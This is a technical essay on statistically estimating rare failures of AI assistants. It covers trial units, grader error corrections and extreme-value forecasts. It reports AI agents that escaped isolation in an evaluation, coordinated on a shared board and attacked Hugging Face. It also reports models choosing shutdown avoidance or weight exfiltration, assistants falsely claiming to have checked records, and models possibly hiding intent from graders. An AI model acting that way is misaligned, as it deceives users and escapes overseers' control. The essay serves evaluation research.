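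Some of that stability comes from the prior. In one HiBayES example, the prior for the average success rate is centered on 50%, which is reasonable for a test of ability. But a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is more than ten standard deviations from that center, so a tester who reused this prior to estimate the rate of false claims could badly overestimate it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses methods that need no prior, but acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies.

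### When every turn is clean

If no turn fails, the clustered standard error is zero and every bootstrap sample also has no failures, but the tester still doesn't know the exact failure rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an artificial individual to the data before the bootstrap. This can keep the interval from shrinking to zero width, but with no real failures, the width depends mostly on the artificial data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Even 10,000 turns can be too few for those error bars if only two turns fail.

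Counting episodes as trials is safer. If 500 independent episodes contain no failure, the usual binomial calculation gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.6% on the share of episodes that contain one. When all episodes have the same length, the share of turns that fail can't exceed the share of episodes with a failure, so 0.6% is also a bound on the turn rate. Both bounds hold however strongly the turns within an episode are correlated.

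Treating the 10,000 turns as independent would give a bound of about 1 in 3,300, twenty times stricter. If the headquarters had good evidence from elsewhere that the correlation is no higher than 0.3, it could claim about 1 in 500. It can't get that evidence from the clean test, which contains no failures to correlate.

By the same method, the pilot's 150 clean conversations show only that at most about 2% of such conversations in the pilot group contain a false claim. To draw conclusions about the whole headquarters, the tester needs to sample more officers as well as more requests from each.

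### From a turn rate to an episode rate

Suppose the assistant makes a false claim in 1 turn out of 10,000 and a supply task takes 200 turns. The number of tasks that contain a false claim depends on how the false claims cluster.

| How false claims occur | Tasks with at least one | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | about 2% | 150 |
| In bursts of 20 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
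| In every turn of a bad task | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The value in the first row is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰. For the second row, 10,000 tasks contain 2 million turns and 200 false claims, grouped into only 10 bursts. In general, if the turn rate is r and every episode has m turns, the episode rate lies between r and m × r, and knowing r alone doesn't narrow that range.

If one false claim is enough to ruin a task, bursts harm the headquarters less than scattered failures do, because they ruin fewer tasks. But bursts are also harder to detect. A test of 150 tasks would have a 95% chance of catching the scattered failures but only a 14% chance of catching a burst.

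### Failures late in a long task

An average rate per turn also hides when failures occur. Time-to-failure analysis, which engineers use for machine parts and doctors for patients' survival, works with the hazard instead. The hazard hₜ is the probability that an episode fails at turn t if it hasn't failed before. The probability of completing T turns without a failure is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

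Suppose the assistant's hazard is 1 in 100,000 per turn for the first 100 turns and then rises to 1 in 1,000, perhaps because it loses track of which records it has opened. Only 0.1% of 100-turn tests would contain a failure, compared with 9.6% of 200-turn tasks. Doubling the result of the shorter test would give an estimate of 0.2% for the longer task, which is almost fifty times too low.

Many test episodes stop before they reach full length, because the budget runs out or the software crashes. Statisticians call these episodes censored. Suppose that a tester starts 1,000 episodes of 200 turns. Two fail in the first 100 turns, and 598 stop at turn 100 for lack of budget. Of the 400 that continue, four fail. Dividing six failures by 1,000 episodes gives 0.6%, but most of those episodes never reached the more dangerous half. The Kaplan-Meier method divides the failures in each stage by the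 number of episodes still running:

1 − (1 − 2/1,000) × (1 − 4/400) ≈ 1.2%

This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk of failure. If a monitor stops any episode that looks suspicious, the episodes most likely to fail disappear from the later stages and the estimate is too low.

Some episodes shouldn't count as trials. *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria*, an appendix to a US military specification, sorts test incidents into several classes, including "no-test". An episode might belong in this class if the test computer crashed before the assistant received its first request. An episode in which the record system timed out should still count, because time-outs also happen in real use.

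### Counting only the chances to fail

Of the assistant's million yearly requests, 900,000 involve no record and never lead to a false claim about one. The limit of 1 in 100,000 requests is therefore the same as a limit of 1 in 10,000 requests that involve a record. If the tester uses only requests that involve a record, showing that the assistant meets the limit takes 29,956 clean trials instead of 299,572.

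As with time-outs, the result holds only while the share of such requests stays at or below the assumed 10%. The tester should also check some of the excluded requests, in case the assistant claims to have consulted a record when nobody asked it to.

The definition of an opportunity should depend on the request and the state of the record system, not on the reply. If the tester counts only replies that mention a record, a new model that mentions records less often will appear to have had fewer opportunities, even on identical requests. Reports should also give the number of opportunities, because "10,000 turns without a false statement" is much weaker evidence if 9,000 of those turns were greetings and thanks.

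### One attack or 700 failures?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. By July 13 the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

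The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Hugging Face experienced one attack. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined it, but they were at most a few percent of all the agents in the evaluation. METR found that the vast majority of the agents using the board on the afternoon of July 11 were taking part.

The 700 agents didn't join independently. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board and had sent over a thousand messages. One agent later sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received its assignments, directly or through others. If the correlation between agents on the board were 0.3 (an invented figure), the design effect would be about 360, and the 1,200 agents would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

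The 58% is also hard to interpret because agents may not have had the same chance to join the attack. The board existed for more than two days before the attack began, so some agents may have finished before they could join. Many runs also stopped at the same time early on July 12, for reasons METR didn't know, which censors the data because some of those agents might have joined later. METR was missing a small part of the communication and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, so its counts are approximate, but small errors wouldn't change the argument.

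If OpenAI wants to know how likely another such evaluation is to end in an attack, the trial is a whole evaluation, and this incident provides one. If it wants to know how readily an agent joins others that are already misbehaving, it can learn something from the 700, provided it treats them as one group. No number of tests on isolated agents can measure this kind of failure, because it depends on contact between agents.

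A tester would instead have to repeat the whole multi-agent run. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) does this for some of its simulations of interacting agents. Its bootstrap resamples whole runs, then the agents within each run. But most of its tests use only one run per condition because of computing costs, so their intervals reflect differences between agents but not between runs. A headquarters that lets many copies of its assistant share a workspace would face the same expense.

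### Declaring the unit before the test

A tester who chooses the unit after seeing the results can choose the one that looks best. One false claim in 500 episodes of 20 turns is a failure in 1 of 500 episodes or 1 of 10,000 turns. The tester should therefore write the choice down in advance, starting from the decision that the test is meant to support. A few rules cover most cases:

- Count what the decision-maker would count. If one false claim spoils a whole supply order, count orders.
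- Draw the sample in groups that are plausibly independent, and report how many groups there were. Turns that share a conversation belong in one group, and so do agents that can communicate.
- Define an opportunity to fail without reference to the reply.
- Fix the maximum length of an episode, and decide how to treat episodes that stop early or are invalid.
- Publish the number of failures per episode along with the totals, so that others can convert the result to a different unit.

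When the unit changes, the limit has to change too. Suppose the assistant's million requests come in 50,000 episodes of 20. If the headquarters mainly cares how many conversations go wrong, it could replace its limit of 10 false claims a year with 10 bad episodes a year, or 1 in 5,000. Demonstrating that takes 14,978 clean episodes, or about 300,000 requests, which is no more than before, and the turns within an episode no longer have to be independent. If the headquarters insists on at most 10 false claims however they cluster, it must allow for episodes in which all 20 replies are false. The limit is then half a bad episode a year, or 1 in 100,000, and the test would need 299,572 clean episodes, or about six years of the assistant's work.

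## What do grading errors do to a rare-failure estimate?

Whatever the headquarters counts as a trial, a grader has to label each one. A clerk would need about 5,000 hours to check 299,572 replies, so a language model will probably do most of the work. A grader can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a trial that contains the failure, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a trial that doesn't. (Many authors report specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate.)

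If the true failure rate is r, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f, the average share of trials that the grader flags is

q = s·r + f·(1 − r)

Most flags come from the first term when failures are common, but when failures are as rare as the staff assistant's false claims, most come from the second term unless f is tiny.

### A hundred false alarms per real failure

Suppose the assistant makes a false claim in 1 of every 100,000 requests. The grader catches every false claim but also flags 1 in 1,000 honest replies, so it is right 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000,000 requests, it flags 10 false claims and about 1,000 honest replies. Someone who counted every flag as a false claim would estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 990, and would get almost the same estimate for an assistant that never made a false claim.

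| False-positive rate | False alarms in a year | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |

A grader's false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of replies it flags, so a high rate is easy to notice. In one of their simulations, Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, so their grader for that behavior can't have wrongly flagged many more than that. Some model graders therefore have false-positive rates far below 1 in 1,000.

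### Missed failures leave no trace

A grader with 50% sensitivity doubles the upper bound on the failure rate that 299,572 clean trials support, from 1 to 2 in 100,000, even if it never raises a false alarm. Getting back to 1 in 100,000 would take about 599,000 clean trials.

A clean result alone doesn't show whether the assistant is honest or the grader is poor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader with a sensitivity of about 20% that checked the work of transaction agents in production. It flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If it had caught each defect independently with a probability of 20%, the chance of missing all 23 would have been less than 1%. This calculation is rough because the 20% refers to patterns of defect rather than single turns, but it suggests that the grader could not detect some kinds of defect at all.

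A tester can estimate the grader's sensitivity only from known failures, which are scarce when the failure is rare. If the grader catches 10 out of 20 known false claims, the estimate is 50%, but the 95% lower bound is 30%. Using 30%, the clean test supports a limit of 3.3 in 100,000. The confidence also falls to 90%, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

The headquarters could create false claims by deleting the lookup from the logs of honest replies. This takes little work, but real false claims may be harder to recognize than manufactured ones.

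### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the tester knows s and f, solving the equation for r gives

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated a grader that recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 hand-labeled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

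*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the correction with a classifier that looked for similar pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers. The classifier recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, so s is 87.1% and f is 3.2%. If it flagged 10% of the pairs in a large set, the corrected share would be 8.1%. If it flagged less than 3.2%, the formula would give a negative share, which the study replaces with zero.

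The staff assistant falls in this range, where the failure rate is far below the false-positive rate f. If f is 1 in 1,000, the grader would flag about 300 of 299,572 honest replies. An assistant at the limit would add three real failures, but the number of flags varies by about 17 from test to test by chance. Even if the tester knew f exactly, the corrected estimate would be negative about 43% of the time.

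In practice, the tester has to estimate f too. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, which in the notation used here is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + r²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of trials that only the model graded, m₀ the number of hand-labeled honest replies and m₁ the number of hand-labeled failures. When r is tiny, the middle term dominates. With 10,000 hand-labeled honest replies, the standard error is about 32 in 100,000, or 32 times the rate that the headquarters wants to measure.

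Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. When the tester assumes slightly wrong values for s and the false-positive rate f, the error in s causes r/(1 − r) times as much bias as an equal error in f. At the headquarters' limit, an error in f causes 100,000 times as much bias as an equal error in s.

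Too few labels can ruin the correction even for common failures. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one film catalog from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction also becomes unstable when s is close to f, because it divides by s − f. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this difference can vary greatly between tested models. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the difference was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying one model's error rates to both can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's cases the corrected result favored the less accurate model with high confidence. A headquarters that replaces its assistant should therefore check the grader again on the new model's replies.

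### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's total without estimating s and f separately. People label a random sample of m trials that the model has also graded, and the tester subtracts the model's average error in that sample:

estimate = flagged share of the large set − (1/m) Σ (model's label − human label)

A label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels an adjustable weight λ:

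estimate = human failure share + λ × (flagged share of the large set − flagged share of the human-labeled sample)

At λ = 0, the tester ignores the model. The best λ depends on how closely the model's labels track the human ones.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots. They used three pairs with 414 to 494 votes each, two model graders, and human labels for 10% of the votes. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for the basic version and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. In some comparisons, uncorrected intervals missed the true rate every time.

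PPI++ clearly performed better there, but the true rates were near 50%, and the simulations in the same paper covered only rates from 10% to 90%. Results calculated from the formulas are much less encouraging for the staff assistant. With 10,000 human labels and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, basic prediction-powered inference has a standard error of about 32 in 100,000, compared with about 3 in 100,000 for the human labels alone. Adding the model's grades makes the standard error about ten times larger because the human-labeled sample contains about ten false alarms and probably no real failures. PPI++ avoids this increase by setting λ to about 1%, but it then reduces the variance by only about 1% compared with using the human labels alone.

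Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a model grader is worth using with the Rogan-Gladen correction. When failures are rare, a grader that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures and can label unlimited trials meets the condition only if its error rate is below roughly the failure rate. None of the seven graders they tried met the condition on one chatbot benchmark, even though failures there were common. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly reports that, in pass-or-fail tests with 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels, the grader's labels helped only if it had high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate.

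Researchers also disagree about which correction is safer. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference is biased if failures are more common in the human-labeled sample than in the test. People who label rare failures often enrich their sample this way. The Rogan-Gladen correction can handle an enriched sample, but only if the grader's error rates are the same in the sample and the test, which Fiedler's results make doubtful.

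To get more from few labels, Shen and colleagues restrict s and f to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped replies by the grader's confidence. The reduction is useful for common failures, but if the human labels include no failures, the range for s reflects only the method's starting assumption.

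### Screening by model, checking by people

Labeling a random sample of replies wastes most of the human effort when failures are rare. In two-stage grading, the grader model screens every reply, and people then check all the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest. If the grader flags about 300 of 299,572 replies, one person can check the flagged ones in five hours, at a minute each. False alarms then take time to check but no longer distort the estimate, provided that the person labels them correctly.

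Let N be the number of trials and U the number that the model didn't flag. If people confirm K₁ failures among the flagged replies and find K₂ in a random sample of m unflagged ones, then

estimated failure rate = (K₁ + K₂ × U/m) / N

Each failure in a sample of 3,000 represents about 100 in the whole test. Even if the clerks find none, the bound on missed failures depends on the sample size.

| Unflagged replies checked, all honest | 95% bound on the rate of missed false claims | Clerk's time |
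|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 hours |
| Nearly all | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 hours |

If the clerks find no false claims among the flagged replies or in a sample of 3,000 others, the headquarters can report an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of false claims. It could have reported the same limit by checking 3,000 random replies without the model.

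To claim a stricter limit, testers need to know something about the grader's sensitivity. If the grader catches all of 20 known false claims, its sensitivity is at least 86% with 95% confidence, and a test with no confirmed failures then supports an upper limit of about 1.2 in 100,000 on the failure rate. That is nearly a hundred times stricter, but it holds only if the 20 known cases resemble the ones nobody has found. The random sample does not require that assumption. I expect most testers to need both the known cases and the random sample, using the sample to check for gross blind spots like the one in *Catching One in Five*.

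The headquarters can also limit the test to requests that involve a record, which cuts it to 29,956 clean trials. A clerk could check them all in about 500 hours, or three months of work, without relying on a model.

### What a grader needs to see

Some failures can be graded without judgment. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses one that a parser can detect, a plain comparison such as "expected == supplied". Dispositional failures are rarely this easy to detect. For example, "I checked the record and the date is right" reads the same whether or not the assistant opened the record.

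| What the grader sees | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| The reply | Whether the assistant claimed to have checked a record |
| The log of its actions | Whether it opened that record |
| Its private reasoning | Whether the reasoning indicated that the claim was untrue |
| Replies to simpler versions of the request | Whether confusion is a likely explanation |

A grader can identify a failure, as the headquarters defines it, from the reply and the log alone. Detecting calculator hacking likewise requires comparing what the model implied with how it used the browser. But the log has to be reliable. If it loses 1 lookup in 10,000, about 10 of the year's 100,000 record requests will wrongly look like false claims, which is as many as the limit allows.

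To label a reply as deception, a grader usually has to infer what the model was trying to do. Williams and colleagues warn that detecting deceptive or strategic behavior often depends on reasoning that openly reveals the model's intent. Future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intent. A grader that relied on openly stated intent would then lose sensitivity, and the measured rate of deception would fall even if the behavior had not changed.

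Forecasts can appear accurate even when the graders make errors. OpenAI used the same fixed graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all deception would halve both the forecast rate and the rate measured after release.

### When people disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. For the staff assistant, one clerk might read "the record shows June 12" as a claim to have checked, while another might not. If such implied claims are five times as common as explicit ones, counting them makes the failure rate six times as high.

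The headquarters should settle such cases in writing before the test. Two clerks can then label each flagged reply separately, with a third deciding when they differ. The share of flagged replies that both clerks flagged is a much more informative check than their overall rate of agreement, which is almost useless. If each clerk flags 10 replies out of 100,000 and they have none in common, that share is zero, yet they still agree on 99.98% of replies.

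Clerks also shouldn't see the model's verdict before they grade a reply. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls human labels toward the model's. In two-stage grading, a clerk who received only flagged replies would know the verdict on each one, so the headquarters should mix in unflagged replies.

### Searching for the grader's mistakes

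The more outputs a grader scores for each prompt, the more likely it is to flag a harmless one by mistake. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful queries and counted the queries with at least one reply that a model grader scored as harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the share was 17.9%, compared with 0.3% for a single reply per query. A false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000 could produce that 17.9% even if the model never gave a harmful reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rate of about 13 in 100,000 could produce the reported 74%. The models may well give harmful replies sometimes, and for Olmo a person could check by reading the flagged replies to 56 queries.

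A program that searches for failures makes this problem worse, because it keeps whatever the grader flags. If the program rewrites requests to the staff assistant until the grader flags a reply, it may find wordings that cause the grader to flag honest replies. A person with access to the log should therefore confirm each case before anyone counts it as a failure.

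## Can failure rates be forecast beyond the size of the test?

Even with a perfect grader, a test of 500 prompts with no failures doesn't show how close the assistant came to failing, because each reply is scored only as a failure or not. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it will be a failure. If the highest elicitation probabilities rise steadily as a tester samples more prompts, the tester can extend the trend to far more prompts than the test contained.

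### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The method has five steps, in which "log" means the natural logarithm:

1. Draw m inputs at random and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate the survival probability S, the share of all inputs that score higher. For the i-th highest of m scores, this is about i/(m + 1).
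4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
5. To forecast the highest score among n inputs, set S to 1/n, solve the line for ψ, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the officers' requests has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The scores at those two points are −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 when the requests become ten times rarer. If it keeps rising at that rate, the score at 1 in 100,000 requests is −1.36, which converts to an elicitation probability of about 2%.

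| Share of requests | Elicitation probability at or above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | forecast |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 100%. Extrapolating from the tenfold growth in probability alone would give forecasts of 10% for the 1-in-100,000 request and 1,000% for the 1-in-10-million one.

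Measuring elicitation probabilities can require a very large number of replies. If a request elicits a failure 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 100,000 replies to see ten failures, and 100 million replies to do the same for 1,000 such requests. Some kinds of output allow estimates that take less effort. Grader errors can also distort the measurements. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest replies would make every request appear to have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, which would hide most of the differences that determine the line.

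### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of a growing sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three forms. A Fréchet distribution arises when very high values are relatively common, as with a power law, and a Weibull distribution when the values have a hard upper limit. Many distributions between these extremes lead to a Gumbel distribution, for which

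S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its location and spread. When ψ is large, the inner term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε for a tiny ε. So log S is approximately −(ψ − μ)/β, a straight line in ψ.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three forms a model's scores will follow. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the model's error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Picking the most dangerous of n inputs is a crude kind of optimization, so −log p for that input might fall in the same way. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the scores for any particular failure will follow the Gumbel form.

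A Gumbel-type tail may still be curved over the range that matters. If the scores in the example followed a normal distribution, which belongs to the Gumbel group, the 1-in-100,000 request would have an elicitation probability of 1.2% instead of 2%. That error is harmless, but other tail shapes cause larger ones. Statisticians describe tail shape with a number ξ, which is zero for the Gumbel group, positive for heavier tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. With the same score and slope at the 1-in-1,000 point, the 1-in-100,000 request would have an elicitation probability of about 14% if ξ were 0.3 and about 0.6% if ξ were −0.3.

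Ten scores are too few to tell which of these is right, because the standard error of ξ is roughly 1/√10, or 0.3. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculated that a tester needs about 1,570 scores above the chosen threshold from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models. If the threshold marks the top 5%, that means about 31,400 prompts per model.

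Zhou's pilot shows that a small sample can be misleading. It measured the toxicity of one model's replies to 2,000 prompts, and 100 of the scores were above the threshold. Adding noise to the model's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test had not detected a problem in the pilot.

The scale of the scores also affects the estimated tail. Zhou's toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1, and on that scale all four models appeared to have heavy tails. After Zhou stretched the scale to remove its upper limit, ξ fell to between −0.18 and 0. This gives some support to the double logarithm, which also removes an upper limit. But for two of the four models the interval for ξ still lay entirely below zero, where a straight-line forecast would be too high. Zhou also measured the toxicity of single replies, not elicitation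 probabilities.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. For the staff assistant, the quantities have these values in the ordinary year described earlier, when 100 of the million requests arrive during a time-out.

| Measure | Definition | Staff assistant, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n inputs | 5% |
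| Behavior frequency | The share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ | 1 in 10,000, for τ = 1% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n inputs once | over 99.99% |

The formula for aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure across n inputs. If the inputs are a random sample from the operational profile, its average value is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the failure rate. This makes it the measure most directly relevant to the headquarters' limit. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities at random, taking ordinary values from the evaluation set and the top 1/m of values from the fitted line.

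Worst-query risk can be low even when the failure rate is too high. If every request had an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000, the worst-query risk would be 0.002%, but the assistant would make about 20 false claims a year, twice the limit. Jones and colleagues found in their tests that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

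In their main experiments, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. Most forecasts used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass without sampling any replies. The researchers fitted the line to evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the true value.

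The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set instead of fitting a line to the top ten. It is called the log-normal method because it treats −log p as log-normal. The table gives the average error as a power of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
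|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was clearly better than the log-normal method, probably because the log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are little help in predicting the worst ones. The line also underestimated the worst-query risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72%.

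Its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Larger evaluation sets made the forecasts more accurate, and forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

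A model can give the same information without using a specific sentence, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability for any query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three for assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would remain the highest. When no query in the evaluation set produced the behavior more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. The forecasts went no further than 10,000 queries and covered only substances for which the first 100 queries had stayed below 50%.

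### Multiple-choice tests of misaligned actions

The experiments closest to dispositional failure used 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and moving the model's weights or other important information outside its developer's control. Each question offered one misaligned action and one acceptable one. The experiments varied the input by using 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, for example, a sales or medical assistant. The elicitation probability was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned action under a given system prompt.

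On single questions, worst-query forecasts were off by about 15% on average, compared with about 32% for the log-normal method. The average errors were factors of about 1.5 and 1.9, respectively, in the harder and more useful cases, where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. When Jones and colleagues averaged the answers over sets of ten questions, the two methods performed about equally well.

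Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model choose the misaligned answer were much less accurate. They were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the log-normal method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

Jones and colleagues caution that they used few synthetic questions, and that a model's choice between two options may not reflect its behavior on open-ended prompts. The second problem is serious for the staff assistant. If its developer asked whether it would claim to have checked a record it hadn't opened, it might always choose the honest option but still make the claim during a time-out. The results do suggest the method can work when nobody is trying to provoke the failure.

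### How much ten points can support

Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals with their forecasts and list adding them as future work. A rough calculation shows how wide such an interval would have to be. Suppose the tail in the example is exactly straight and the true value for the 1-in-100,000 request is 2%. Even the most efficient fit to the ten highest of 1,000 scores would give forecasts between about 0.2% and 13% in 95 out of 100 repetitions. This range reflects only random variation in which requests land in the evaluation set. Errors in measuring the elicitation probabilities would widen it.

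*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the least-squares line also tends to forecast too high, even when the tail is exactly straight, because the highest scores in a sample tend to be rarer than their assumed positions imply. This bias grows as the line is extrapolated further. In the example, the average forecast score would correspond to about 5% instead of 2%. The bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates, and why the overestimates grew in longer forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum note that assuming different positions for the ten scores can remove the average bias, but not the random error.

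*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* plots 95% bands for its forecasts, which widen as the extrapolation gets longer. The bands account for sampling error but not for curvature in the true relationship or uncertainty from choosing the starting point. The true rate can therefore fall outside such a band more than 5% of the time, even if the band is calculated correctly.

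A tester can also avoid the line altogether. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n later queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues tried this with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, using 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict results for the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the predicted group was only a little more than twice the size of the group used to predict it. The formula also can't forecast a failure probability higher than the highest one in the test, because F(τ) is 1 for any τ above that value, which makes the predicted risk zero.

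### When the test misses a kind of input

Suppose the headquarters applies the method to 1,000 of the staff assistant's ordinary requests. Only 1 request in 10,000 arrives during a time-out, so there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary lookups with elicitation probabilities near 1 in 20,000, and the line through them stays close to that value. Among the next 100,000 requests, about ten will arrive during a time-out, each with an elicitation probability of 1 in 20. The forecast will be too low by a factor of about 1,000, and the headquarters will not be able to detect the error from the ten points.

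If a kind of input makes up a share ε of the population, the chance that it is missing from m test inputs but present among n later ones is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

A better curve would not help, because the scores of ordinary lookups contain little information about requests sent during a time-out. If the sample happens to include one time-out request, its score will be far above the other nine and will distort the line in the opposite direction.

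Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts seriously underestimated failure rates on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which used different models and prompts that one model had written from a few templates. Those prompts are probably more alike than prompts from thousands of real users, so the earlier success rates may be too optimistic for ordinary use.

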